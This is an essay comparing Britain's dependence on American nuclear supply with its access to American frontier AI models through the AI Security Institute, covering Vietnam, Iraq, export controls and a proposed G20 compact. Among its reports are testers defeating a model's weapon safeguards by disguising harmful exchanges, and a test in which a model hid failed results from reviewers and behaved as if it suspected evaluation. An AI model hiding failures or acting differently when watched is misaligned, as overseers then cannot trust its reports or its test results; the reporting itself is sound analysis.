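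The nuclear relationship may have softened what Wilson said about Vietnam. But Britain's need for American financial support is enough to explain his tone, and he refused to send the troops Johnson wanted.

Harold Wilson neither obeyed Washington over Vietnam nor influenced it. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited London in February 1967, Wilson tried to broker a deal in which the Americans would stop bombing if North Vietnam stopped sending troops south. Chester Cooper, an American official, was in London helping him. After Wilson had given Kosygin the terms, Washington hardened them, requiring the infiltration to have stopped before the bombing did. Wilson was humiliated, and the talks failed. Hanoi might have rejected the softer terms anyway, but Britain clearly had no influence over American policy even in a negotiation it was hosting.

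Australia bought no nuclear missiles and received no warhead designs, but unlike Britain it sent troops to Vietnam. A battalion went in 1965, and eventually about 60,000 Australians served and more than 500 died. The Australian government wanted to keep the United States committed to defending South-East Asia and feared communism and Indonesia, so it was keener on the war than some of Johnson's advisers. Canada had no such nuclear supply either, but sent no troops.

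Britain refused to send troops to Vietnam during the decade when, according to Scott, it was in America's pocket. This was the most important American request that a British government turned down during the Cold War. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that nuclear supply compels Britain to support American policy.

### NATO's nuclear planning

West Germany gained more than any other ally on nuclear questions in the 1960s, although Britain's access should have mattered most on these questions because British officials knew things that other allies did not.

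The Americans had designed the multilateral fleet, which Britain resisted, largely to give the West Germans a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of their own. Johnson stopped pushing the fleet at the end of 1964. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested a committee instead, and in December 1966 NATO ministers agreed to create the Nuclear Planning Group. It began with seven members. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and smaller allies took turns in the other three. France, which had its own bomb, stayed out.

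West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. It got its seat because it supplied the largest European army in the alliance and because any nuclear battle would probably take place on its soil. Washington also wanted it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and West Germany might have wanted a bomb if it had no say in nuclear planning. In terms of the earlier model, the Americans stood to lose a great deal by excluding it.

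A seat in the group brought only consultation, but members did help draft policy. Denis Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, and his West German counterpart, Gerhard Schröder (not the later chancellor), led the drafting of guidelines on how NATO might first use short-range nuclear weapons. The alliance adopted a provisional version in 1969. Healey's officials presumably drew on what Britain had learned from its own weapons, so access may have improved British arguments, but it did not give Britain a higher class of membership than West Germany.

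Twenty years later, Britain and West Germany disagreed over American plans to replace Lance, an ageing short-range nuclear missile based mainly in West Germany. Margaret Thatcher wanted NATO to commit to the replacement and avoid negotiating with Moscow about such weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl wanted to delay the decision and start talks, because he faced an election and voters knew that the missiles would explode in East or West Germany.

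At the NATO summit of May 1989, President George H. W. Bush brokered a compromise closer to Kohl's position. NATO put off the decision until 1992 and agreed in principle to negotiate once cuts in conventional forces had begun. Thatcher got a promise that the talks would not abolish short-range missiles altogether. A year later, with the Warsaw Pact collapsing, Bush cancelled the replacement.

Thatcher had thirty years of nuclear exchange, Trident on order, and an American president whose own officials had favoured modernisation. But Bush needed somewhere to base the missile, and Kohl could make that impossible by refusing to have it in West Germany. One summit doesn't prove that privileged access was worthless, and Thatcher's objections probably kept the compromise from going further.

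### Iraq, 2003

Critics of British dependence cite the Iraq War more than any other case. Britain sent about 46,000 service personnel, while France and Germany opposed the war and Canada declined to take part. But Australia, which had no nuclear supply to protect, also joined the invasion, with about 2,000 personnel.

The counterfactual test can be applied to the Iraq war because Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry (2016) had access to the British government's internal papers. At the end of 2001 the government thought that containing Saddam Hussein had broadly worked. Its declared aim afterwards was to disarm Iraq, whereas the Americans wanted to remove the regime. Britain also wanted the United Nations inspectors to have time to finish, and the Security Council to support whatever followed. The American timetable for war ruled that out. The Inquiry concluded that on these points, and on planning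 for the occupation, the government had decided it was "right or necessary to defer". Britain therefore changed its policy to fit an American policy that stayed mostly the same.

The Iraq Inquiry says Tony Blair "undoubtedly influenced" the American decision to go to the UN Security Council in the autumn of 2002, but failed to change Washington's chosen approach on the other critical decisions. A scholar writing for ISSF, a forum on international security, thinks this understates his influence, because officials in the Bush administration had fought hard against going to the UN and against Blair's request that Bush support the "Road Map" for peace between Israel and the Palestinians.

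The objection is fair, because opponents of the UN route would hardly have bothered to resist it if it had been an empty gesture. But Blair was again supporting one side of an argument within the US government. Sir Kevin Tebbit, the top official at the Ministry of Defence, had found on a visit to Washington in December 2001 that the State Department already wanted to work through the UN, while the Pentagon took a much harder line.

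Blair could in theory have bargained harder. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of the military options for an invasion of Iraq* reports that Sir David Manning, his foreign policy adviser, thought the Americans particularly wanted special forces, aircraft and the use of bases in Cyprus and Diego Garcia. By January 2003 the Americans had also given British troops a large part in the attack from Kuwait. Briefing notes for Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the chief of the defence staff, described those troops as "a lynchpin crucial to success of the overall plan". A dependent ally should be best placed to bargain when, as here, its supplier wants something new from it.

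But Blair had chosen not to present British aims as conditions of British support, because he thought he would persuade Bush more easily from the inside. He did not press for firm assurances about the occupation. The Irish Times' *Chilcot report* quotes the Inquiry's view that Britain took "false comfort" from his closeness to the president. Manning asked for another month or six weeks for diplomacy, but Britain got less time than that.

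The larger role also made it harder for Britain to threaten to leave. The Ministry of Defence warned Blair's office on 8 January that the role would give Britain "a significant voice" but would put it in "a very awkward position" if the Americans went ahead on terms Britain disliked. In March, with a Commons vote still to come, Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, had to consider going to war without the British, so their role was evidently replaceable.

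### What officials feared losing

According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British government deferred partly because it hoped for influence and partly because it feared that "vital areas of co-operation" would suffer if it gave less than full support. The second reason looks like anticipatory compliance. It supports part of what critics such as Plesch have long argued, because ministers apparently did limit their choices to protect something the Americans supplied, although it is hard to find out what that was.

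The most promising document is a minute titled "Iraq: What If?", which Tebbit sent to Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, on 14 January 2003. Hoon had asked him privately what would happen to the relationship if Britain stayed out of an American war fought without a second UN resolution. Tebbit expected "significant damage", worse than other countries would suffer, because the Americans would "feel betrayed by their partner of choice". He thought foreign policy and security would be affected first. The minute then listed specific risks to British interests, but the government had not declassified that list when the Inquiry published its report.

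The list may well have included nuclear help. Tebbit ran the department responsible for Trident, and it would be odd if a full survey of the relationship had omitted it. Sir Martin Gilbert, a historian on Chilcot's panel who had read the letter, told Tebbit that its points went far beyond "our military or even our intelligence relationship", but did not mention nuclear weapons.

At the same private hearing of the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Tebbit said that by Christmas 2002 he had expected the penalties of breaking with the Americans to be "very severe". Another panel member, Sir Lawrence Freedman, asked him what they would have been. Tebbit answered that it would have been awkward to leave a joint venture after going so far into it, and that the damage would have been much smaller if Britain had declined to take part in March 2002. His answer did not mention Trident, although he was speaking in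 private to one of Britain's leading nuclear historians.

Britain's need for American missiles and warhead parts was the same in both months, so it cannot explain why the expected penalty grew. Access to them could still have been part of what Britain stood to lose, and the risk of losing it could have risen as the Americans came to rely on British troops. But Tebbit attributed the growing penalty to broken expectations, an explanation that would apply equally to an ally with no nuclear weapons. His minute was also narrower than the advice he had given Hoon over Christmas in a handwritten note, now lost, which urged ministers to stop and discuss the whole policy before going on.

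Other witnesses were just as vague about nuclear matters. The Inquiry heard that the British armed forces wanted to stand by the American military because they "crucially depended" on it, which could refer to many things, including satellites and spare parts. In explaining why the government deferred, the Inquiry itself names defence and intelligence cooperation. No official in that account gives nuclear supply as a reason for joining the war.

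Blair gave a different reason in his memoirs, writing that he knew he would finally be with the United States "because it was right morally and strategically". He added that breaking the partnership would have done it major long-term damage. He therefore acted from both conviction and fear, and his account can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

The Inquiry thought the fear was exaggerated. It accepted that directly opposing the Americans would have done serious short-term damage, but doubted that this would have broken the partnership. It did not think that simply holding to Britain's own conditions would have caused any fundamental or lasting change in the relationship. It pointed to earlier disagreements, including Suez, Vietnam and Grenada, and to France and Germany, whose relations with Washington recovered despite the bitterness of 2003.

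France and Germany are weaker evidence than they look. Neither had spent a year planning the invasion of Iraq with the Americans, so neither could betray them in Tebbit's sense, and Germany had no national nuclear force for Washington to stop supplying. The British precedents are better evidence, but Britain refused to join the Vietnam War from the start, and no British government had ever pulled out so late.

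### Plesch's foreign-policy argument

If Iraq cannot support Plesch's argument, the argument depends on his other cases, mainly Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. He says that Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence officials strongly opposed it, and that Sir Geoffrey Howe voiced doubts until Thatcher aligned Britain with American policy as part of what Britain gave in return for Trident.

Thatcher did overrule her officials, but she had already got something in return for her support. At Camp David in December 1984 she backed research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Reagan agreed to four points, including that any deployment would have to be negotiated because of existing treaties. Governments that had no Trident deal to protect also joined the research. In December 1985 Britain signed an agreement to take part, and West Germany signed one three months later. Italy, Israel and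 Japan followed. All of them wanted research contracts and Reagan's goodwill. The governments of France, Canada and Australia declined to take part.

Plesch's testimony from insiders is more useful, though his fuller quotations weaken it slightly. Sir Frank Cooper, formerly the top official at the Ministry of Defence, agreed in the 1980s that the Americans had too much influence over British defence policy. This is narrower than Plesch's claim about foreign policy in general, and it fits the bargaining over ships and air defence that came with Trident. Clive Ponting's remark about keeping the material flowing was about "American nuclear and intelligence material", not nuclear material alone. He may have been right that Britain gave something up in return, but he does not say how much of it was for warheads.

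| Ally | American help with a national nuclear force | Troops to Vietnam | Agreement on missile defence research | Joined the invasion of Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | warhead designs, materials and missiles | no | yes | yes |
| Australia | none | yes | no | yes |
| Canada | none | no | no | no |
| West Germany, later Germany | none | no | yes | no |
| France | some secret advice from the 1970s | no | no | no |

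Each time Britain went along with Washington in these cases, at least one ally that received no American nuclear supplies did too. France is a slightly imperfect comparison because it received some American help. From the 1970s, American experts secretly guided French weapon designers, often by telling them whether their approach was right. France still opposed the Iraq war, but unlike Britain, it could have maintained its nuclear force without the United States.

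The table cannot rule out an effect of nuclear supply, because Britain differs from these countries in so many other ways, most obviously in language and intelligence sharing. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes. Britain and Australia fought in the Iraq war while Canada and New Zealand did not, so membership did not determine whether a country fought. But Britain's intelligence sharing is unusually deep, and a witness before the UK Parliament listed "unmatched levels of intelligence sharing", nuclear cooperation and military interoperability as parts of one relationship. Several allies have only the intelligence sharing, but every ally with the nuclear help has both, so comparing allies cannot completely separate their effects.

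The party in power also mattered. Australia's conservative governments sent troops to Vietnam and Iraq, while the Australian Labor Party opposed both wars. If Labor had been in office in 1965 or 2003, Australia's record would probably look quite different, even with the same American nuclear supply. Britain had a Labour government both times, so party explains its decisions less than the difference between Wilson and Blair does.

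The allies also perceived threats differently. Vietnam seemed much closer to Australian leaders than to British ones. By 2003 the attacks of 11 September had persuaded Blair that terrorists might get hold of unconventional weapons, and he would have believed this even if the United States had not supplied Britain's missiles.

### Larger samples

Research on ordinary arms supplies offers more cases. John Sislin's *Arms as Influence* (1994) examined 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to change a recipient's behavior through arms transfers. Somewhat fewer than half succeeded, so supplying arms evidently gives Washington some power over recipients, but far from control. However, counting attempts leaves out cases in which a recipient complies in anticipation of American pressure, as Plesch suspects Britain does.

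Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li avoided that problem in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011) by looking at what recipients did whether or not Washington had made a demand. They measured cooperation from 1990 to 2004, mainly with a database of reported events that scores how friendly or hostile one government's actions are towards another. Because aid may increase cooperation and cooperation may attract aid, they estimated both effects together. With few exceptions, more American military aid was associated with less cooperation. Governments that cooperated also tended to get less aid afterwards.

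One explanation, close to Keohane's account of small allies, is that Washington gives most to the governments it most needs to keep as allies. The finding counts against any general rule that military supply makes recipients obedient, but it applies poorly to Britain. Most recipients were poorer states that received grants or training, and many could turn to other suppliers, whereas Britain pays for its missiles and has nowhere else to buy them.

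Votes in the UN General Assembly seem to be a better measure for Britain, since every member votes on dozens of nuclear resolutions. Simply counting how often a country votes with the United States is misleading, because the resolutions change from year to year. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), by Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, places every government on a single scale. It uses resolutions that recur in nearly the same words to separate changes in a government's position from changes in the agenda. Britain is towards the American end of the scale, but so are the other Western allies.

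Britain's agreement with the United States in nuclear votes is also weak evidence of subordination. In December 2016 both countries voted against negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but so did France, Germany, Canada and Australia, which all relied on nuclear deterrence, whether their own or America's. Britain has also voted differently from the United States. For most of the 2000s it supported the yearly resolution in favour of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the second Bush administration opposed almost alone. In 2024 Britain, France and Russia cast the only votes against a UN study of the effects of nuclear war, while the United States abstained. Britain seems to have voted as a state protecting its own nuclear weapons, and these votes had little consequence for it either way.

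Even a perfect measure of agreement would run into a problem of arithmetic. Suppose researchers score Britain and *n* similar allies on how far they defer to Washington, and Britain comes top. If nuclear supply had no effect and each country were equally likely to come top, Britain would still do so with a probability of

1 / (*n* + 1).

With the four other allies in the table, that is one in five. To reach one in twenty, the usual standard in statistics, researchers would need nineteen allies that resembled Britain in every relevant way except the nuclear supply, and that many do not exist. More British votes would give a more precise measure of how Britain behaves, but they would not solve this problem, because they would all come from one country with one language, one set of intelligence ties and one history.

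Comparing Britain with itself over time avoids some of these problems, and the timing does not favour the claim that nuclear access made Britain obedient. Britain gave way over Suez before it had American nuclear supplies, and refused to fight in Vietnam while it was waiting for Polaris. It joined the Iraq war the year before part of the MDA came up for renewal, which fits Plesch's account better, but only internal papers could show whether the two were connected. Declassifying the list of risks in Tebbit's minute would probably do more to settle the argument than analysing many more votes.

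## What allied access to frontier AI has bought so far, 2023–2026

Nobody has declassified any papers on Britain's access to American AI. The record covers only three years, and much of it is press statements and anonymous briefings to reporters. It still allows a reasonable test of what access is worth, because in 2026 Washington twice interrupted Britain's access to new models and, by most accounts, twice restored it. We can compare what Britain asked for each time with what it got.

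### Testing by invitation

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The ministerial foreword to its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The original Sputnik had helped Macmillan get a treaty, but the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 produced only a general agreement that governments could test developers' models. No British law obliged the companies to cooperate.

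Politico reported in April 2024 that several of the companies had not yet let AISI test their models before release. The leading laboratories later did so, but still voluntarily, and AISI has no power to stop a release, whatever it finds. Testers normally reach a model through a connection to the developer's computers and hold no working copy, so the developer can revoke their access at once.

A developer may still act on the findings. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, said testers from AISI and its American counterpart had attacked the safeguards meant to stop Claude from helping people make dangerous weapons. The testers found a way to disguise harmful exchanges so that the usual detectors missed them. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards in response, instead of just blocking that one trick.

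This meets the counterfactual test fairly well, since Anthropic had not known about the flaw and said it made the change because of the discovery. But this account comes from Anthropic, which credits the two institutes jointly, so AISI's share is unclear. Anthropic had also invited the attack because it wanted stronger safeguards. One company changed its engineering, but American policy stayed the same.

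The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected to how little such tests oblige anyone to do. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, its response to an AISI report on an Anthropic model, points out that in any other industry a failed safety test would lead to a recall and delay the next product. The group is right that AISI could require neither a recall nor a delay, so the institute's findings matter only if a company or a government chooses to act on them.

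### Early access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their systems first. AISI was one of the few bodies able to test it.

Britain used this access quickly. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do hacking that had previously required rare expertise. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the ministers cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Anthropic had already announced the danger, so AISI mainly contributed independent confirmation. This was useful because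 ministers could not easily have based a national warning on a company's description of its own product.

The tests also interested other governments. On 28 April Liz Kendall told reporters that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and that many of them wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute (AISI) (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Britain announced a pact with Australia in May, and DSIT (2026) said AISI was sharing its methods through an international network of similar bodies. By then AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported that it was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-stage cyberattacks from start to finish.

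Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. Britain was therefore about two months ahead. It owed this lead to Anthropic's confidence in AISI, and probably to AISI's experience of testing earlier models, since no American official is known to have arranged it.

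### The June order

In early June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version for the general public. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, without a licence. It did so through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and can be sent without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

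Anthropic then turned off both models for everyone, Americans included, to make sure it complied (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. In the House of Lords, a peer complained that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes.

The letter and Anthropic's compliance are on the record, but the reasons for the order come mostly from unnamed people. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* traces the order to warnings from Amazon and other companies that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, for malicious purposes. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to such problems. The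 administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms, and were still fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to declare the company a supply chain risk.

None of these reasons related to British conduct. Britain lost something because of an American decision about American concerns, as it had when Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946.

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for an exemption that would give British nationals and companies both models back, according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), which reprints a New York Post report. An unnamed official told the Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". An unnamed source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance", as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea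 for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. Neither remark was an official answer, and people who brief newspapers may sound firmer than the negotiators did, but Britain got no exemption.

On 16 June a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, and had used that access to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This is evidence of real access, but it did not spare British users from the order. British testers had examined the models before Washington acted, but if Semafor is right, the warnings that persuaded the administration came from Amazon. AISI may have given Anthropic or the Americans similar warnings in private.

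### What lifted the controls

The government relented in two stages. On Friday 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He explained that the company had worked with the government on the risks and made significant progress (Fortune, 2026). Semafor reported that the first release went to American companies. Fable 5 was still unavailable.

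On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the danger that they would reach the wrong people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the American government. Access began to return on 1 July.

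The reversal therefore seems to have depended on what Anthropic promised in its daily talks with officials. There is no good evidence that an ally affected it. Lutnick's explanations concern the company and the models, and Americans were the first to benefit. If British pressure had caused the reversal, Britain would probably have got some early relief, such as permission for AISI to resume its tests while everyone else waited.

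Allies may have had a small effect behind the scenes. Chatham House mentions attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a scheme giving "trusted partners" access to advanced AI, and complaints from several friendly governments would have made a long ban politically harder to sustain. Anthropic also had foreign customers to win back, which gave it its own reasons to press for a complete lifting. But these pressures would have helped Britain and the EU equally. The EU lost its newly offered access within days and, Chatham House presumes, got it back when the controls ended. AISI had put Britain well ahead of the EU in April but made no visible difference in June.

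Washington remained involved in decisions about access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its interest extended beyond its quarrel with Anthropic. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that officials were now choosing which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves in their respective programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official said that the government did not provide approvals for releases by private companies.

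If the two sources were right, foreign members of such programmes now needed the goodwill of the American government as well as the company's. AISI had spent nearly three years earning the laboratories' trust, but that trust could no longer guarantee it access to a model.

### The September request

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

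A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the stated aim as making sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the White House had asked "because they're American companies" and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report the next day. The White House did not reply to reporters, and the two companies declined to comment.

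When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that his institute did not have the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It is unclear whether the company was following the White House request both times or had its own reasons.

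The official's claim that the policy was settled is also a little odd, because only a few months earlier AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. Either American agencies had gone first that time too, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the story broke. Good relations between leaders evidently did not protect AISI's access, though the White House may have made its request before the meeting.

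The September request was milder than the June order. Washington asked to test models first, and British businesses did not lose any model they were already using. But the request affected AISI's core work, because a tester that gets a model only after the Americans have finished has less time to find problems before release, and may have none.

### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, so developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The Telegraph attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

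This is the best candidate for a case of British influence in the AI record, and the first two parts of the counterfactual test are fairly easy to apply. An American official had told Politico what Washington wanted, London obviously wanted its access back, and within about three weeks the policy had reportedly moved towards the British position. The report mentions only Britain, so this time London seems to have got something that other allies did not.

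The third part, on what explains the change, is harder. The credit for Narayan comes from a British newspaper, and no American has confirmed it on the record. British officials had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a minister's achievement. There are at least two other possible reasons for it:

- American agencies may have finished the checks they wanted, or worked out how to do them without excluding AISI.
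- Washington was becoming keener on oversight for its own reasons. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents with their models, and an administration moving that way had less reason to obstruct a friendly tester.

British lobbying probably at least brought the decision forward. The White House is unlikely to have remembered AISI so soon without being prompted, and Britain's request was easy to grant. AISI's tests cost the American government nothing and might expose a flaw that its own agencies had missed. In June, by contrast, Starmer had wanted an exemption from a security order only days old, and granting it would have undermined the reason for the order.

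But the access Narayan won only put Britain roughly back where it had been in the spring, with no published promise that Washington would not make the same request about the next model.

### Findings, warnings and rules

Access has given Britain three things that bear on governance, in very unequal amounts. The technical findings are the most solid. AISI has helped at least one developer repair its safeguards, and it measures what models can do without a commercial interest in the results.

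Britain has also gained early warning, but its value depends on what the government does with it. Ministers told businesses in April that AI was changing cyberattacks. In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Seven months' notice had not been enough to protect a large ministry, though nobody knows how many other attacks the April warning helped to stop.

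There is very little evidence that allied access has changed American rules. Washington adopted new requirements in 2026, including the incident-reporting rule of 9 October and the commitments it took from Anthropic in June, and both resemble measures British officials wanted. But the commitments came out of talks between Anthropic and the US government, and there is no sign that AISI or a British minister proposed the incident-reporting rule. American officials also had plenty of their own reasons to want reports of security failures at American companies.

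AISI's clearest influence has been on the British government. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he had the letter published the next day. The full text is on GOV.UK (AI Security Institute, 2026). The directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could become more capable faster than people could learn to oversee and control it. They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

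Part of the letter's argument did not depend on privileged access, because any government could have quoted the figures it used. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the letter cites figures the companies reported themselves, including Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

AISI's own test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is different, because only a tester could have produced the results. By Faisal's account, the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85 per cent of runs that someone was examining it. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so AISI could keep its access and still learn less from it. The test also suggests that access to OpenAI's models was working again by November, though Faisal does not say whether AISI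 had this model before its release.

### Did Britain hold its tongue?

In return for access, Britain might have avoided rules that American companies or the American government disliked, and there is some evidence for this. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. The government denied that it had followed Washington, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Newspapers reported later that month that ministers had delayed a promised AI bill, partly to align with Trump.

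This could be anticipatory compliance, but protecting AISI's access is not the obvious motive. The companies controlled that access in early 2025, and the White House had not yet interfered with it. Ministers wanted investment from American technology firms and feared American tariffs. Either concern would have been enough to make them cautious, and no published paper shows which one mattered.

Britain's behaviour in the autumn of 2026 counts against a strong version of the argument. Narayan was due to speak in London on 12 October, the day after news broke that AISI had regained its access. According to Butcher, he planned to say that the laboratories must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. A government worried about losing access again might have chosen a blander message. Narayan was also preparing to amend a cyber security bill so that operators of critical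 infrastructure would have to report AI-related breaches.

Narayan was contradicting Trump on a subject of some importance to him. Trump had argued that American AI developers should largely police themselves, and he had recently presided over a ceremony in Washington at which AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. No punishment has become public, though less than two months had passed by early December.

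Britain still shows some restraint in regulating AI companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute (AISI) as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A law that forced companies to submit their models would make AISI less dependent on their goodwill, but it could lead them to delay releases in Britain or cooperate more grudgingly. In late November, Burnham's government asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but it did not announce a legal duty to accept that help.

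### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main attempt to influence the rules goes through the G20, the group of large economies, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. He had pledged at the United Nations in September to use it to seek common safety standards. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he wanted an agreement called the Manchester Compact, after the city where he will host the leaders the following November. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it:

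- AI systems do what people want, and people can tell when they are going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is central to the plan. It is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Its tests give British proposals some technical authority that a government without access would find hard to match. Access to American models might therefore bring Britain influence over France, Canada or Australia, even if it brings little over the United States. But AISI would have much less to teach other countries if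 Washington cut off its access to the models.

The G20 presidency also rotates among members, so Britain did not get it because of AISI, and any country holding it in 2027 could put AI on the agenda. A country without a testing institute could propose much the same four guardrails, though it would probably know less about how to check whether a developer was meeting them.

The United States is the hardest member to persuade because most of the companies the compact would cover are based there and Trump prefers voluntary promises. The second guardrail may be the easiest for him to accept, because his task force already requires developers to report security incidents. The third would be harder if it meant foreign experts inspecting American models before American agencies had finished with them. The White House tried to prevent that in September.

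The G20 works by consensus and cannot compel anyone. In November 2025 the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit, so Burnham could in principle get them to agree an AI compact without the United States. But that compact would leave out most of the developers whose models AISI tests. He could also get an American signature by making the text vague, though it would then be hard to say that American policy had changed.

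Burnham's timetable may also be too slow. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that it could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. He told the MPs that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit to act. Two days earlier, he had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what governments should do, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

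## How far the British nuclear case applies to AI

Differences between the two cases limit how much one can learn about AI from British nuclear history, though not all of them work against the ally. Macmillan had to persuade a president because only the American government could supply his missiles, while Burnham can telephone the heads of the companies that make the best AI models.

Writers on AI governance have mostly drawn on other parts of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works in four groups: early attempts to control atomic energy, strategy and arms races, international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and safety regulation. None of these groups is about an ally that depends on another country's supply. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, that private companies lead its development,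 and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, because it can show that a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI. That is a good reason to compare Britain's nuclear access with allied access to AI one mechanism at a time.

### Holding a missile and borrowing a model

Britain has its missiles at sea and could probably keep them working for many months if the United States withdrew its support. Allied users of American AI have no working copy, only access that can be revoked. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when Washington restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, businesses that relied on them stopped in the middle of tasks. Most customers had no remedy under their contracts because Anthropic was obeying the law and could not fix the problem itself.

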